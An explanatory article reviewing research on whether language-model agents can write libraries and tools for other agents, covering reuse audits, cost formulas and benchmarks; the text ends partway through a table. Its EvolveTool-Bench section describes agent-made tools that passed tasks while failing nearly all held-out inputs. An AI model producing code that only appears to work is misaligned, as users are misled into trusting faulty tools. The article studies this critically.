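# Can language model agents write software libraries for other agents, and how can this be tested?

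## What does it mean for a library to be usable by an agent?

A software library is a package of code that other programs import so that programmers don't have to write the same thing twice. For example, a program that works with tables may import the Python library pandas, and a program that takes options on the command line may import a library that sorts the typed text into names and values. Other code uses a library through its interface, or API, which consists of names, arguments and results. Until recently, people designed these interfaces for other people. Now an agent may write the library, and a different agent may have to work out how to use it.

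An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading files, running commands and acting on the results. The model only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. According to *Agent harnesses*, a page in the software company Modular's handbook, the harness keeps the state of the conversation, presents the available tools, carries out approved actions, returns the results, and decides whether to prompt the model again or stop. It can also cap the time and money a task may use. How the harness does all this affects the quality of the work. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write libraries and then had other agents write programs with them. One model designed clearly weaker libraries in one harness than in another. Any result about an agent therefore applies to a model in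 a particular harness with particular settings.

The question has become practical because agents already write a large share of some companies' code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, reported this figure itself, and it counts the lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* later reported a higher figure from Anthropic's stock-market filing, more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a "contribution", so the two percentages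 do not establish a trend.

Neither percentage measures how much of this code other agents go on to call. Orlanski and colleagues expect that agents will soon work more with code designed by agents than with code designed by people, which is plausible, but they give no count. Anthropic comes closer to the issue by defining good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Its evidence that Claude's code works is a set of statistics on working sessions, with Claude as the judge. To assess whether engineers can understand and build on the code, it relies on the impressions of its staff. Many of them think Claude's code has roughly caught up with human code, though there is no full consensus. But human opinion is a weak guide to whether another agent can build on the code.

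### From a function to a library

The smallest unit of reusable code is a function, a named piece of code that takes arguments and returns a result. People who build agents usually use "tool" to mean a single function that the agent can call directly, described by a name, a short text and a list of arguments. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool more formally as a function interface to a computer program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the call and its arguments. The survey also counts the external libraries that code-writing models import as tools. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing tools with libraries, because an agent sees the result of a tool call at once, whereas a library call sits inside a program that may run long after the agent has finished.

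An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. According to Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?*, the model generates a structured request, the harness intercepts it and passes it through the server, and the output is added to the conversation history that the model receives next. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code attached, for a particular kind of work. The harness can wait to load a skill until a task needs it. *Agent Harness*, an unsigned online guide, recommends this technique to keep unneeded descriptions out of the model's input.

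| Unit | Typical content | How an agent uses it | Usual lifetime | Usual users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | A few lines of code | Calls it in the code it is writing | That of the surrounding program | One program |
| Tool | One function and its description | Requests a call, which the harness runs | One session or many | Agents in one harness |
| MCP server | A set of related tools | Requests calls through the protocol | As long as someone runs the server | Any agent whose harness connects |
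| Skill | Instructions, optional scripts | Reads it and follows it | Until someone edits or removes it | One person's agents, a team's, or the public's |
| Library | Dozens to thousands of functions and types | Imports it into a program | Often years, over many versions | Programs its maker has never seen |

Tools, skills and libraries overlap. A tool may be a thin wrapper around a library function, and a skill may tell an agent which library to import. Some systems also build a collection by extracting reusable functions from programs or proofs they have already written, which researchers call library learning. Still, size and lifetime change what the maker has to get right. Someone writing a function for one program can look at that program, but the maker of a library has to choose names, defaults and limits for programs that do not exist yet.

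### One program and an unfamiliar library

In one of the test problems that Orlanski and colleagues built, an agent must write `site-plan`, a command-line program in Rust. Its two subcommands share a group of "lifetime" options, and the user must give exactly one option from that group. Another option, `--resource`, takes exactly two values, a source and a destination, and the user may repeat it. The user may type the site's name as `-ndocs`, `-n=docs`, `-n docs` or `--site-name=docs`. The help text must be arranged in groups and be 72 columns wide.

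The agent writing `site-plan`, the consumer, finds the argument-parsing library clirs in the folder `/library`. Another agent, the designer, wrote clirs from a list of required capabilities. The consumer has an hour and no internet access.

An agent using a library can read its documentation, examples and source code, and can write a few lines of code, compile them and run them. But it has to guess where to look and what to search for. The designer may have called the rule "exactly one of these options" a group, a choice, an exclusive set or something else, and a search for the wrong word returns nothing. The agent also has to guess how the library behaves where the documentation has gaps. For example, some parsers read the value in `-n=docs` as `docs`, while the old Unix getopt convention reads it as `=docs`. The agent can find out which applies with a trial run, but only if it thinks to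 do one.

Many of its guesses will come from clap, the established Rust library for this job. In the benchmark clap is the production library, meaning the human-written library that serves as the standard of comparison. Suppose `site-plan` also needed a `-v` option that counts how often the user typed it. Two versions of clirs, one by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, have these lines in their introductory examples:

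```rust
Arg::new("verbose").short('v').action(ArgAction::Count)
Arg::count("verbose").short('v')
```

The upper line is how a programmer would write it with clap. The lower line is shorter, but an agent relying on its memory of clap will not write it without reading the documentation.

Reading documentation uses tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. If a harness appends each file to the conversation and resends the conversation at every step, the model processes that file many times. For example, an agent might open a 4,000-token README at the fifth step of a 47-step run, the average length Orlanski and colleagues measured for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, at high reasoning effort with production libraries. Unless the harness trims the history, the README is part of the input to 42 further steps, about 168,000 tokens in all, though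 providers commonly discount repeated input. Over all the benchmark's problems, Luna used an average of 4.26 million tokens per program with a production library and 1.46 million with none. Reading accounts for only part of that gap, since a consumer with a library also spends steps trying it out.

So the consumer has a real alternative. It could ignore the folder and write its own parser.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

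A library is correct if it does what its maker promises. For clirs, that means all four spellings of the site's name yield `docs`, and a command line with two lifetime options produces an error. The strict way to check is a held-out conformance test, which covers all the promised behaviour, using inputs the maker never saw. A maker's own tests are weaker evidence, because a misunderstanding in the code tends to appear in the tests too.

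Correct code may still be hard to find or understand. If clirs provides a check for "exactly one of these options" under a name the consumer never searches for, the consumer will write its own. Both clirs and `site-plan` will then work, so no test of either will reveal that the same logic exists twice.

Usability also includes the library's effect on the consumer's program. Suppose clirs documents its option groups well but has no way to share one between subcommands. The consumer finds the feature and uses it correctly, but still has to declare the lifetime options twice. To measure this kind of excess code, Orlanski and colleagues compare the program with a reference solution, which is an expert's short program for the same task, written with the production library. Their simplicity score, from 0 to 1, measures how close the consumer's program comes to the reference in size and complexity.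 A program twice the reference on every measure scores 0.5. Luna's programs averaged 0.60 with production libraries and 0.44 without any library, but the share of tests they passed hardly differed (84.5% and 86.1%), so the tests alone would not have shown that the libraries helped.

The last property is that the library also works for tasks its maker did not foresee. The designers of clirs received two or three sample programs, a list of capabilities, and an instruction to include whatever users would reasonably expect. Users of such a library may expect it to accept any unambiguous prefix of a long option, such as `--verb` for `--verbose`. Of the 33 versions of clirs in the benchmark, 24 had no easy way to provide this. Those versions could work well for the sample programs, but anyone writing a later program that needed the feature would have to build it themselves.

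These properties can conflict. A single function that does everything `site-plan` needs would make `site-plan` very short but would be little use to any other program. A library of small, general parts adapts to more tasks, but each consumer has to find the parts and combine them. The right balance depends on who the consumer is, and programmers learned most of what they know about it from human consumers.

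### How a machine consumer may differ from a human one

*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) argues that software needs redesigning once agents are its users. It says that people can infer missing context and recover from ambiguity, but that the same gaps become major causes of failure for agents. It therefore calls for every interface to specify its inputs, outputs, constraints, side effects and ways of failing. The paper reports no experiments. Its argument is stronger for remote services, where an agent sees only the description and a gap may well cause it to fail. An agent using clirs has the source code and a compiler, so it can often settle a doubt for itself, though this takes extra work. Four narrower claims about agents as users also bear on libraries. All are plausible, but each could turn out to be wrong or to describe an effect too small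 to matter.

Language models learn well-known libraries during training. A model that has seen thousands of programs written with clap can write another without reading the documentation, and Orlanski and colleagues observed agents using well-known libraries from memory. No model has learned clirs this way. If the effect is strong, agents will find a new library easier to use when it imitates an established one, even where the older design is clumsy. Human developers also have habits, so agents differ from them only in degree. An experiment could measure the effect by comparing agents that use imitative libraries with agents that use original ones on the same tasks.

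An agent also normally starts each task with no memory of the last. A developer who spends a week learning a difficult library can benefit for years, but the benchmark uses a new agent for each of the 13 command-line programs to be built with clirs, so 13 agents have to learn the same library. This suggests that a library that becomes easy to use only after long experience is a poor fit for agents. That is less true when a harness keeps notes between tasks or someone writes a skill that summarizes the library.

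Every token an agent reads costs money, but it is less clear how much this expense matters. Across the three consumer models in the benchmark, a production library added an average of $0.14 to the cost of a program. That is trivial compared with an engineer's hourly pay, but it adds up over millions of runs. Long inputs also use up the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, so Wang and colleagues want descriptions that are detailed enough for correct use but still compact.

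The last claim is that agents copy examples. In one set of instructions, Orlanski and colleagues told designers that a model looks for the example nearest its task, copies it, and turns to the reference documentation only when no example fits. This is an assumption written into a prompt, though in the logs of their experiments consumers did reproduce import lines they had seen in documentation. People copy examples too, but if agents do so more consistently, a library's examples matter more than the elegance of its design, and a single clumsy example in the README of clirs would reappear in many programs.

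## Do models reuse the tools that other models write?

A tool is worth the cost of making it only if it continues to be used. An early argument for letting models make tools was that this reuse could save money. In 2023, a call to OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than 15 times as much as a call to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the expensive model write one function for each type of problem and the cheap model call it for every problem of that type.

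### A strong designer and a cheap consumer

One of their six tasks is a puzzle that gives clues about the order of five objects. GPT-4, the designer, sees three example puzzles and writes a general Python function to solve them. If the function doesn't run, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again, up to three times. Its function for this puzzle tries all 120 possible orders and picks the one that satisfies the clues. GPT-4 then turns three further puzzles into calls to the function and checks the answers. When a check fails, it can correct the call but not the function. The system then puts the function and the example calls into a prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the consumer, receives this prompt with a new puzzle and writes one call in the same style, which the system runs.

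The checking step is a weak test, because three puzzles can't test a function thoroughly and error messages helped a designer correct a mistake in only 2 of 60 trials. According to Cai and colleagues, the step is useful mainly for its example calls, which show the consumer how to turn a question in English into arguments that the function accepts.

The next table gives accuracy on 240 test problems per task and how often each model, as designer, wrote a function that passed the checks.

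| Task | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4 alone | Usable tools, GPT-4 as designer | Usable tools, GPT-3.5 as designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 66.4% | 79.7% | 88.8% | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 61.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Closing brackets | 20.4% | 92.2% | 63.6% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sorting words | 59.2% | 98.3% | 90.9% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
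| Remainder problems | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Finding a meeting time | 18.9% | 100.0% | 55.6% | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

These models are long out of date, but it is still instructive that the results depended on which model made the tool and which used it. When GPT-3.5 failed as a designer, it was usually because its function worked only on the examples it had seen. Weak consumers also failed. The small older model ada got 3.0% right on the ordering puzzle with the same GPT-4 function. A stronger consumer was not always better, though. On the bracket task, GPT-4 scored 87.5% with the tool, less than GPT-3.5, because it sometimes closed brackets itself before passing the text to the function. When Cai and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a chain of reasoning written by GPT-4 instead of the function, its accuracy on the ordering puzzle was only 36.8%.

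### How many uses does a tool need?

Cai and colleagues put the cost of solving n problems at roughly nc + C with a tool and nC without one, where c is the price of a cheap call and C the price of an expensive one. Making a tool often takes several expensive calls, so it is clearer to give the making cost its own symbol, M. The tool saves money when

M + nc < nC, which is the same as n > M / (C − c).

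Suppose, for illustration, that a cheap call costs 1 unit, an expensive call costs 15, and making the tool takes ten expensive calls, so that M is 150. The tool then pays for itself at the eleventh problem, since 150 / 14 is about 10.7. Solving 240 problems costs 390 units with the tool and 3,600 without it. But if only one problem ever needs the tool, the total is 151 units, when a single expensive call would have cost 15. Failed attempts raise the threshold. If only three attempts in five yield a usable function, as with the ordering puzzle, and a failure costs as much as a success, the expected cost of making the tool is 250 units, and it takes 18 problems to recover that cost.

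For a library, n is the average number of uses per tool, including tools that are never called. The formula also assumes that the cheap model with the tool does as well as the expensive model without it, which was not true for the ordering puzzle.

Each test set in these experiments held 240 problems of one type, so n was large by design. Real requests arrive in a mix of types, so Cai and colleagues added a third model, the dispatcher, which either picks an existing tool or asks for a new one. It picked the right tool about 95% of the time and was about 96% accurate in judging whether a problem needed a new one. However, the six types of problem were very different from one another, and few real workloads divide into such distinct types. Cai and colleagues noted the lack of good datasets of recurring everyday requests.

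### From single tools to growing libraries

Other systems soon changed parts of this scheme. In CREATOR (Qian and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a general function for a single problem and then applies it to the particular case. The function doesn't have to be reused. By the formula, writing a function for one use wastes money, so any benefit has to come from something other than savings. Qian and colleagues suggested that a model reasons better when it handles the general method and the particular numbers separately.

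CRAFT (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) builds a set of functions in advance and retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a new problem. TroVE (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) adds functions to its toolbox as it solves problems. For each problem it generates 15 programs: five that don't use the toolbox, five that include a new helper function, and five that import an existing one. It then chooses the most common answer. It also periodically removes functions that it seldom uses.

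ReGAL and LILO, both from 2024, start from finished programs. In ReGAL, a language model rewrites programs so that they share helper functions, then runs them to check that the results are unchanged. LILO uses a conventional algorithm to find repeated patterns and a language model to name and document them. Because a repeated pattern already occurs more than once, a function extracted this way has some reuse from the start, at least in the old programs. Later researchers have tried the same idea on several whole codebases at once.

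All five systems beat the baselines of their day, but those scores are out of date because far stronger models have replaced the ones the systems used. Many researchers took higher accuracy in such results to mean that the library was helping, and that inference is still of interest.

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) applied library learning to mathematics. The system writes proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs, and builds a library of lemmas, which are small proven results that larger proofs can cite. Its prover component breaks a theorem into smaller claims, retrieves related lemmas and assembles a proof. Its evolver component proves claims that the prover has requested and rewrites stored lemmas to make them more general. The evolver thus designs the library that the prover uses. Over four runs the system accumulated more than 20,000 lemmas.

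### What the audits counted

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, searched the published logs of those runs for lemmas that appeared in more than one solution. Only 1,233 lemmas, about 6% of the library, were given to the prover in its final attempt at a problem it solved. The four runs solved 495 problems in total. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. To allow for small edits, the researchers also searched for just the lemmas' names. Six names appeared in two solutions, and no name appeared in more than two.

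TroVE had no published logs, so the auditors ran it again on MATH, a set of competition problems in seven subjects. The final toolboxes held 15 functions in total, and four subjects had none. Across 3,201 questions, a function written for one problem contributed to a correct answer on a later problem three times, twice for `is_prime` and once for `is_perfect_square`. This count excludes stored lines such as `import math`, which a model may well write even without a toolbox.

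Neither count proves that models can't reuse tools. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that MATH offers little to reuse, because its questions are so varied and existing Python packages already cover what the questions have in common. The mathematics package sympy, for example, has its own test for primes. The LEGO-Prover logs cover only the last step of successful attempts, so they would not show a lemma that helped the evolver prove another lemma.

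The auditors therefore tested both systems without shared libraries. In LEGO-Prover, they gave each problem its own store, so that nothing could pass from one problem to another. On 12 problems, over two trials, this version solved one fewer than the original. In TroVE, they replaced the five importing attempts with extra attempts of the other two kinds, keeping the total at 15. TroVE was more accurate without its library in three of the four subjects they tried, and the difference was statistically significant in two of those. Twelve problems are too few to settle much, but the TroVE result is stronger evidence because accuracy rose in most subjects with the same number of attempts.

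The auditors suggest that other parts of these systems' designs, rather than the libraries, may explain the reported gains. For TroVE, they point to the vote among 15 answers, which tends to cancel out occasional errors. For LEGO-Prover, they point to self-correction, in which the evolver retries claims that the prover failed to prove.

### Could an unused lemma still serve as an example?

The original LEGO-Prover paper had allowed for low direct reuse. It said that many lemmas could not be used directly in another proof but were still "very helpful as reference examples for formalizing the main problem". This is reasonable, since programmers also learn from code they never import, and a search for exact copies would miss that kind of use.

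Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) tested the claim in *LLM Library Learning Fails*. They ran LEGO-Prover again with three newer OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini) and measured how much of each lemma appeared in the finished proofs. To do this, they calculated the smallest share of a lemma's words that would have to be deleted or replaced for the lemma to appear inside the proof. Extra words in the proof between the lemma's words don't count, since a lemma would normally be only a fragment of the proof. If 5 of a lemma's 20 words need changing, for example, the lemma is 75% present.

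Proofs in the same field share a lot of vocabulary, so some overlap will occur by chance. As a control, the auditors used lemmas from the same library that the system had not retrieved, so the prover had never seen them. If retrieved lemmas serve as examples, they should resemble the finished proofs more closely than the control lemmas do.

Retrieved lemmas resembled single proofs more often than lemmas the prover had never seen. Of the 189 successful proofs with GPT-4o-mini, 13 contained a retrieved lemma word for word. But when the auditors counted only lemmas that resembled two or more proofs, the retrieved lemmas did no better than the unseen ones. No lemma appeared word for word in more than one of the 273 successful proofs across all the models. So the prover used lemmas, but each helped with only one problem, much like a sub-step of that problem's own solution.

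Comparing words can't detect a proof that borrowed only an idea from the library. The auditors' other experiment accounts for such borrowing, since any help from the library, direct or indirect, should increase the number of theorems proved for the same money.

The original evaluation compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method in which a model turns an informal proof directly into a formal one, and allowed both the same number of attempts. But LEGO-Prover's attempts cost far more, partly because the evolver runs in the background throughout. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues put the cost at about six times that of Draft-Sketch-Prove with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and 14 times with o3-mini. The original comparison therefore left out most of M in the formula.

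| Model, and share of the test problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With the larger models, LEGO-Prover's apparent lead over the baseline disappears when both have the same budget. Because a library might need time to reach a useful size, the auditors also let the baseline run longer, until it had cost about as much as a full LEGO-Prover run. The baseline stayed level or ahead throughout with the two GPT-4o models. The auditors ran out of money before completing the comparison with o3-mini.

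One weakness of the audit is that it did not reproduce LEGO-Prover's original score. LEGO-Prover originally reported 45.5% on these test problems with GPT-3.5, but scored only 25.8% in the new run with a supposedly better model. The baseline came close to its old score. The auditors tried varying the prompts and found no explanation. LEGO-Prover may have worked better in its original form, but the logs of the original runs also contain almost no reuse, so a higher score in those runs would not be evidence that the library helped.

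The pattern may extend beyond mathematics. The 2024 paper on DynaSaur, an agent that writes its own actions as code, reported record results on a benchmark for general assistants but little direct reuse of the agent's library. The auditors suspect that extra computation also explains the record results, but they did not test this.

### Recent systems that do show reuse

Several papers from 2026 count reuse directly and report much higher figures, but they don't all count the same thing. Some report the share of a library's tools that are used repeatedly, which indicates whether making them was worthwhile. Others report the share of occasions on which an agent used something from the library, which can be high even if most of the library goes unused.

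Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) use the first kind of count in *Beyond Static Tools*. Their system writes Python functions while it solves science problems, splits each one into its smallest useful parts, and rejects any part too similar to one it already has. On SciBench, a set of college-level problems, 71% of its functions were used at least twice and 21% at least ten times. Only 6% of CREATOR's functions were used at least twice, as expected of a method that makes a function for each problem. The new system's share was 35% on SciEval, another set of science questions, and 94% on SciEvo. But Lu and colleagues built SciEvo with their own system's tools, so the 94% is weak evidence of reuse on new problems. The system also deletes rarely used functions once the library passes 500, which inflates the percentages if they cover only the functions that remain. Reuse dropped when Lu and colleagues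 applied a materials science library to chemistry without adding to it, with only 13% of its functions used at least twice.

*LAGO* (2026) uses the second kind of count. Its library stores "options", reusable specifications for sub-agents that each carry out part of a task. Across three systems, 78.8% to 86.4% of the sub-agents that carried out work came from the library, and the system created the rest from scratch. In a separate run of 150 tasks, 276 sub-agents came from the library and 51 were new. The paper cautions that this count measures how often a system retrieves from the library. A system that always fetches the nearest match will have a high rate whether or not the match helps.

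In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested whether reusing tools improves agents' work. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 simulated office tasks and a shell, a command line where an agent can run any code. In one condition, the agents also had a folder that persisted between tasks, and the prompt encouraged them to save reusable tools there.

| Benchmark and model | Tools made | Used in a later task |
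|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany (software company), Opus 4.8 | 21 | 12 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 12 | 6 |
| APEX-Agents (finance, consulting, law), Opus 4.8 | 32 | 14 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 |

Agents used 42 of the 75 tools (56%) in a later task, and called one script for extracting text from documents 254 times. The models were strong and the work was realistic, but this reuse brought no detectable benefit. Compared with using the shell alone, the average score changed by −1.6 percentage points on TheAgentCompany and −0.2 on APEX-Agents, both within the margin of error. Token use rose in three of the four cases. Saved tools were also no more reliable than fresh code. With GPT-5.5 on TheAgentCompany, 83.7% of calls to saved tools succeeded, compared with 88.3% of fresh commands. Success here means only that the call reported no error, whereas the benchmark EvolveTool-Bench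 distinguishes correct reuse from incorrect reuse.

The cost formula may explain this. For Cai and colleagues, C − c was the difference in cost between an expensive model and a cheap one. In the Microsoft experiment, the same model made and used the tools, so each use saved only the effort of writing the code again, which is small for a strong model. On APEX-Agents, the median shell call was 12 lines long without saved tools and 5 lines with them. Saving seven lines does little to offset the effort of making, finding and remembering a tool.

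Agents do reuse earlier code when they build larger pieces of software, where reuse can save more work. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 series of programming tasks, each with five steps in one codebase. Every step began with a fresh session, but the instructions listed the agent's earlier functions and encouraged their use. The tasks also guaranteed opportunities for reuse, which MATH may have lacked, since the reference solutions called an average of 2.4 earlier functions per step. Depending on the model and harness, agents called between 67.0% and 86.4% of the functions they could have reused. The average fell from 83.9% at the second step to 69.1% at the fifth, although the agents had opened nearly all the relevant code.

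Ma and colleagues then varied what one model, Qwen3.7-plus, received about its earlier work. It reused 30.0% of its functions when given no information, 67.8% when given a list of their names, arguments and behaviour, and 29.2% when given the complete source code. With the source code, it tended to write the same logic again instead of importing it. Only the list came with encouragement to reuse, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that an agent that reads code as an example may duplicate it in its own program. In both this experiment and the Microsoft one, the model was meant to reuse its own functions, so neither result shows how readily a model adopts another model's work.

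## Do agent-made tools work beyond the task they were made for?

An agent that reuses a tool may give it inputs that the tool's maker never tried. The reuse audits of 2024 and 2025 counted how often agents reused tools, but these counts don't show whether the answers were right. A tool that returns a wrong answer without an error message can be worse than no tool, because the agent might have got the right answer by writing new code.

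*EvolveTool-Bench* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) tested whether tools work beyond their original task by saving what agents wrote during a series of tasks and then running it on new inputs.

### A session of eleven tasks

The benchmark groups its tasks into sessions of 11. An agent starts each session with a small library of ready-made tools and can add its own as it works. Each task has one of six roles. The main results count only the tasks that have a reliable automatic check.

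| Role | Tasks per session | What the agent has to do | Graded tasks, over eight sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | Use the ready-made tools | 0 of 24 |
| Gap | 2 | Supply something the library lacks | 15 of 16 |
| Variant | 2 | Solve a similar problem, by reusing a tool or writing another | 15 of 16 |
| Composition | 1 | Combine several tools | 4 of 8 |
| Regression | 1 | Repeat something that worked before the library grew | 8 of 8 |
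| Adversarial | 2 | Cope with unusual inputs | 9 of 16 |

The eight sessions use custom file formats and numerical problems, so a model can't just recall the solution from its training. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, worked through all eight three times under each of five protocols. "No-Evolution" gave it only the ready-made tools. "EvoSkill-style" let it write down strategies in words but not make tools. "One-Shot" let it write tools without testing them. "ToolMaker-style" added a loop of running, diagnosing and rewriting the code, and "CREATOR-style" had the model decide whether it needed a tool before writing one.

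Haiku completed between 28.7% and 35.8% of the graded tasks, depending on the protocol, and did best with One-Shot. Each protocol had only 153 graded attempts, so the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance. As in the Microsoft experiment with office tasks, making tools brought no detectable benefit. These scores depend heavily on which tasks are counted. The same model scored 66.7% with only the ready-made tools in an earlier version of the benchmark, which counted all 99 of its tasks, including those without a reliable check.

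Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also classify each reuse of an existing tool as correct if the agent passes the task and incorrect if it fails. In all the protocols that produced tools, about two-thirds of reuse was incorrect. But the rate was similar when the agent had only the ready-made tools, so many of these tasks probably failed for reasons unrelated to the tool. A task's result is therefore poor evidence about the tools used in it, and testing the tools directly is more informative.

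### Replaying 222 saved tools

The benchmark covers 16 capabilities, such as decoding a particular file format. For each one, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy wrote a held-out conformance suite before any agent had made a tool. A typical suite has 11 inputs, about half ordinary and half deliberately difficult. They then repeated the experiment with the three protocols that produce tools, saved every tool, and ran each one on the suite for its intended capability.

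| Protocol | Saved tools | Tools with any correct answer | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-Shot | 119 | 0 | 0% |
| ToolMaker-style | 19 | 0 | 0% |
| CREATOR-style | 84 | 7 | 4.9% |

Of the 222 tools, 215 (96.8%) got every input wrong, but the agents that made them completed about a third of their graded tasks, much as before. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call this "silent rot" because nothing during the session reveals it.

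One of these tools was a decoder for ABR, a custom binary format. Such a decoder has to match the bytes in a file to the correct fields. A gap task in the first session gives the agent an opportunity to write one, and four later tasks can reuse it. In a CREATOR-style session, Haiku wrote a decoder called `decode_arise_binary_records`. Haiku passed half of the session's graded tasks, with one case of correct reuse and none of incorrect reuse. These results showed no sign of a fault in the decoder, but it failed on all 12 held-out inputs.

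Kaliyev and Maryanskyy explain that a task tests only the call it needs, on data much like the data the agent was looking at when it wrote the tool. Suppose every name in the task's file is eight letters long. A decoder meant for ABR files in general could pass the task by always reading eight bytes for a name, but it would misread any file with a shorter or longer name.

Haiku did sometimes write a function that worked as described. In the next session, also with CREATOR-style, it wrote a function that checks whether records have the required fields. This function was right on all 11 held-out inputs in all three runs.

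### Could the tests themselves produce the zeros?

Fitting a tool too closely to one example explains why it would fail some new inputs, but it is a weaker explanation for failing all of them, since a decoder that can read one simple file should usually be able to read another. A mismatch between the tests and the tools would also produce zeros. Each agent chose its own signature (the function's name, its arguments and the form of its result). If a test passes raw bytes to a function that takes them encoded as text, or checks for a list when the function returns a dictionary, even a perfect decoder will score zero on every input.

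Kaliyev and Maryanskyy do not describe how the replay adapts its inputs to a tool's own signature. They defend the tests mainly by reporting that hand-written versions pass all 16 suites, after they repaired two test entries that no program could have passed. This shows that the tests can be passed, but the hand-written versions presumably have the signatures that the tests expect. The record checker is better evidence, because it got full marks with a signature that an agent chose, so the replay works with at least some agent-chosen signatures.

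However, the test suites seem poorly matched to many other tools. The replay scores each tool on everything its original task required, even if the tool was only a helper for one step. One-Shot produced 119 tools in 24 sessions, which contain only 48 gap tasks, so many of the tools were probably helpers or repeated attempts. In a gallery of tools from related runs with Claude Sonnet, a larger model, `hmac_sha256` and `compute_crc32` also score zero for correctness. Both are named after standard calculations in Python's own library, and it would be surprising if a model got them wrong on every input. At least eight of the gallery's ten tools also handle exactly half of the difficult inputs without crashing, despite doing very different jobs. This suggests that the scores depend partly on how the tests call the tools.

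The replay is still a good reason not to trust a tool just because it passed a task. But 96.8% is not a reliable estimate of how many agent-made tools are wrong, both because of the possible mismatch and because the figure comes from one small model. One Sonnet session had a similar result, with a 95% completion rate and an ABR decoder that got every held-out input wrong, but that is a single tool under the same kind of test. The protocols are also adaptations, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy warn against judging the original CREATOR and ToolMaker systems by them, because the originals had material to work from that these tasks don't supply.

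### Tools with a fixed interface

The original ToolMaker avoids any mismatch because the user decides on the arguments before the agent writes any code. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which turns published research code into tools. It receives a one-sentence description of the task, a link to the code, and a list of arguments with an example value for each. An agent installs the code in a clean environment, explores it, and writes a Python function that does the task. The system runs this function on the example values, and the model judges whether the result looks plausible, without access to the correct answer. If it doesn't, the model diagnoses the problem and rewrites the function.

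Wölflein and colleagues tested ToolMaker on 15 tasks, mostly medical, such as training a classifier on microscope images of tissue. They tested each finished tool on two or three new calls with different argument values and data, and counted it as correct only if it passed every test on every call. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ToolMaker got 12 of the 15 tools right and passed 37 of the 42 new calls. OpenHands, a general coding agent, got 3 right with the same model. On seven tasks, its installation script crashed before there was a tool to test.

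One of ToolMaker's failures had a cause similar to the one that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy give for the ABR decoder. The tool `esm_fold_predict` takes a protein's sequence and predicts which parts of the protein touch. It passed two of its three new calls but failed the other, whose sequence contained a mask token, a placeholder for an unknown part. The example sequence had no mask token. When the researchers added one to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed all three calls.

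These results are much better than the zeros in the replay, but ToolMaker had an easier job in one respect. It built on working research code, so the scientific method was already correct, whereas Haiku had to write its decoders from scratch. Wölflein and colleagues also chose only code that they had managed to install and run themselves. Two or three new calls are also too few to test a tool thoroughly. The researchers warn that real scientific work involves unusual cases that their tests don't cover, and a tool can pass all of these tests and still have a security flaw.

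### When the agent also designs the interface

In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) leave the design of the tools' arguments to the model instead of fixing them in advance. They collected 86 working MCP servers with 508 tools and had models recreate them from descriptions of what users need. For example, the original server for Airbnb listings has one tool for searching and another for the details of a listing, and the search tool requires a location but treats dates and prices as optional. The model has to make such decisions itself before writing the code behind the tools.

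The benchmark measures the result at four levels. The lowest level checks whether the server starts, responds and returns a valid registry (a list of its tools in the standard format). At the second level, which tests the interface, a program pairs the new tools with the original ones by the similarity of their names and arguments, and the score falls for missing or surplus tools. The third level uses unit tests, which call a tool with given inputs and compare its output with the expected one. A stricter set adds extreme and invalid inputs. At the last level, a fixed small model, Qwen3-14B, attempts tasks with the new server and again with the original, and another model judges both attempts.

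Xia and colleagues compared writing everything in one pass with a loop of up to ten steps in which the model could run and repair its code.

| Measure (from 0 to 1) | GPT-5.1, one pass | GPT-5.1, with loop | Gemini 3 Flash, one pass | Gemini 3 Flash, with loop |
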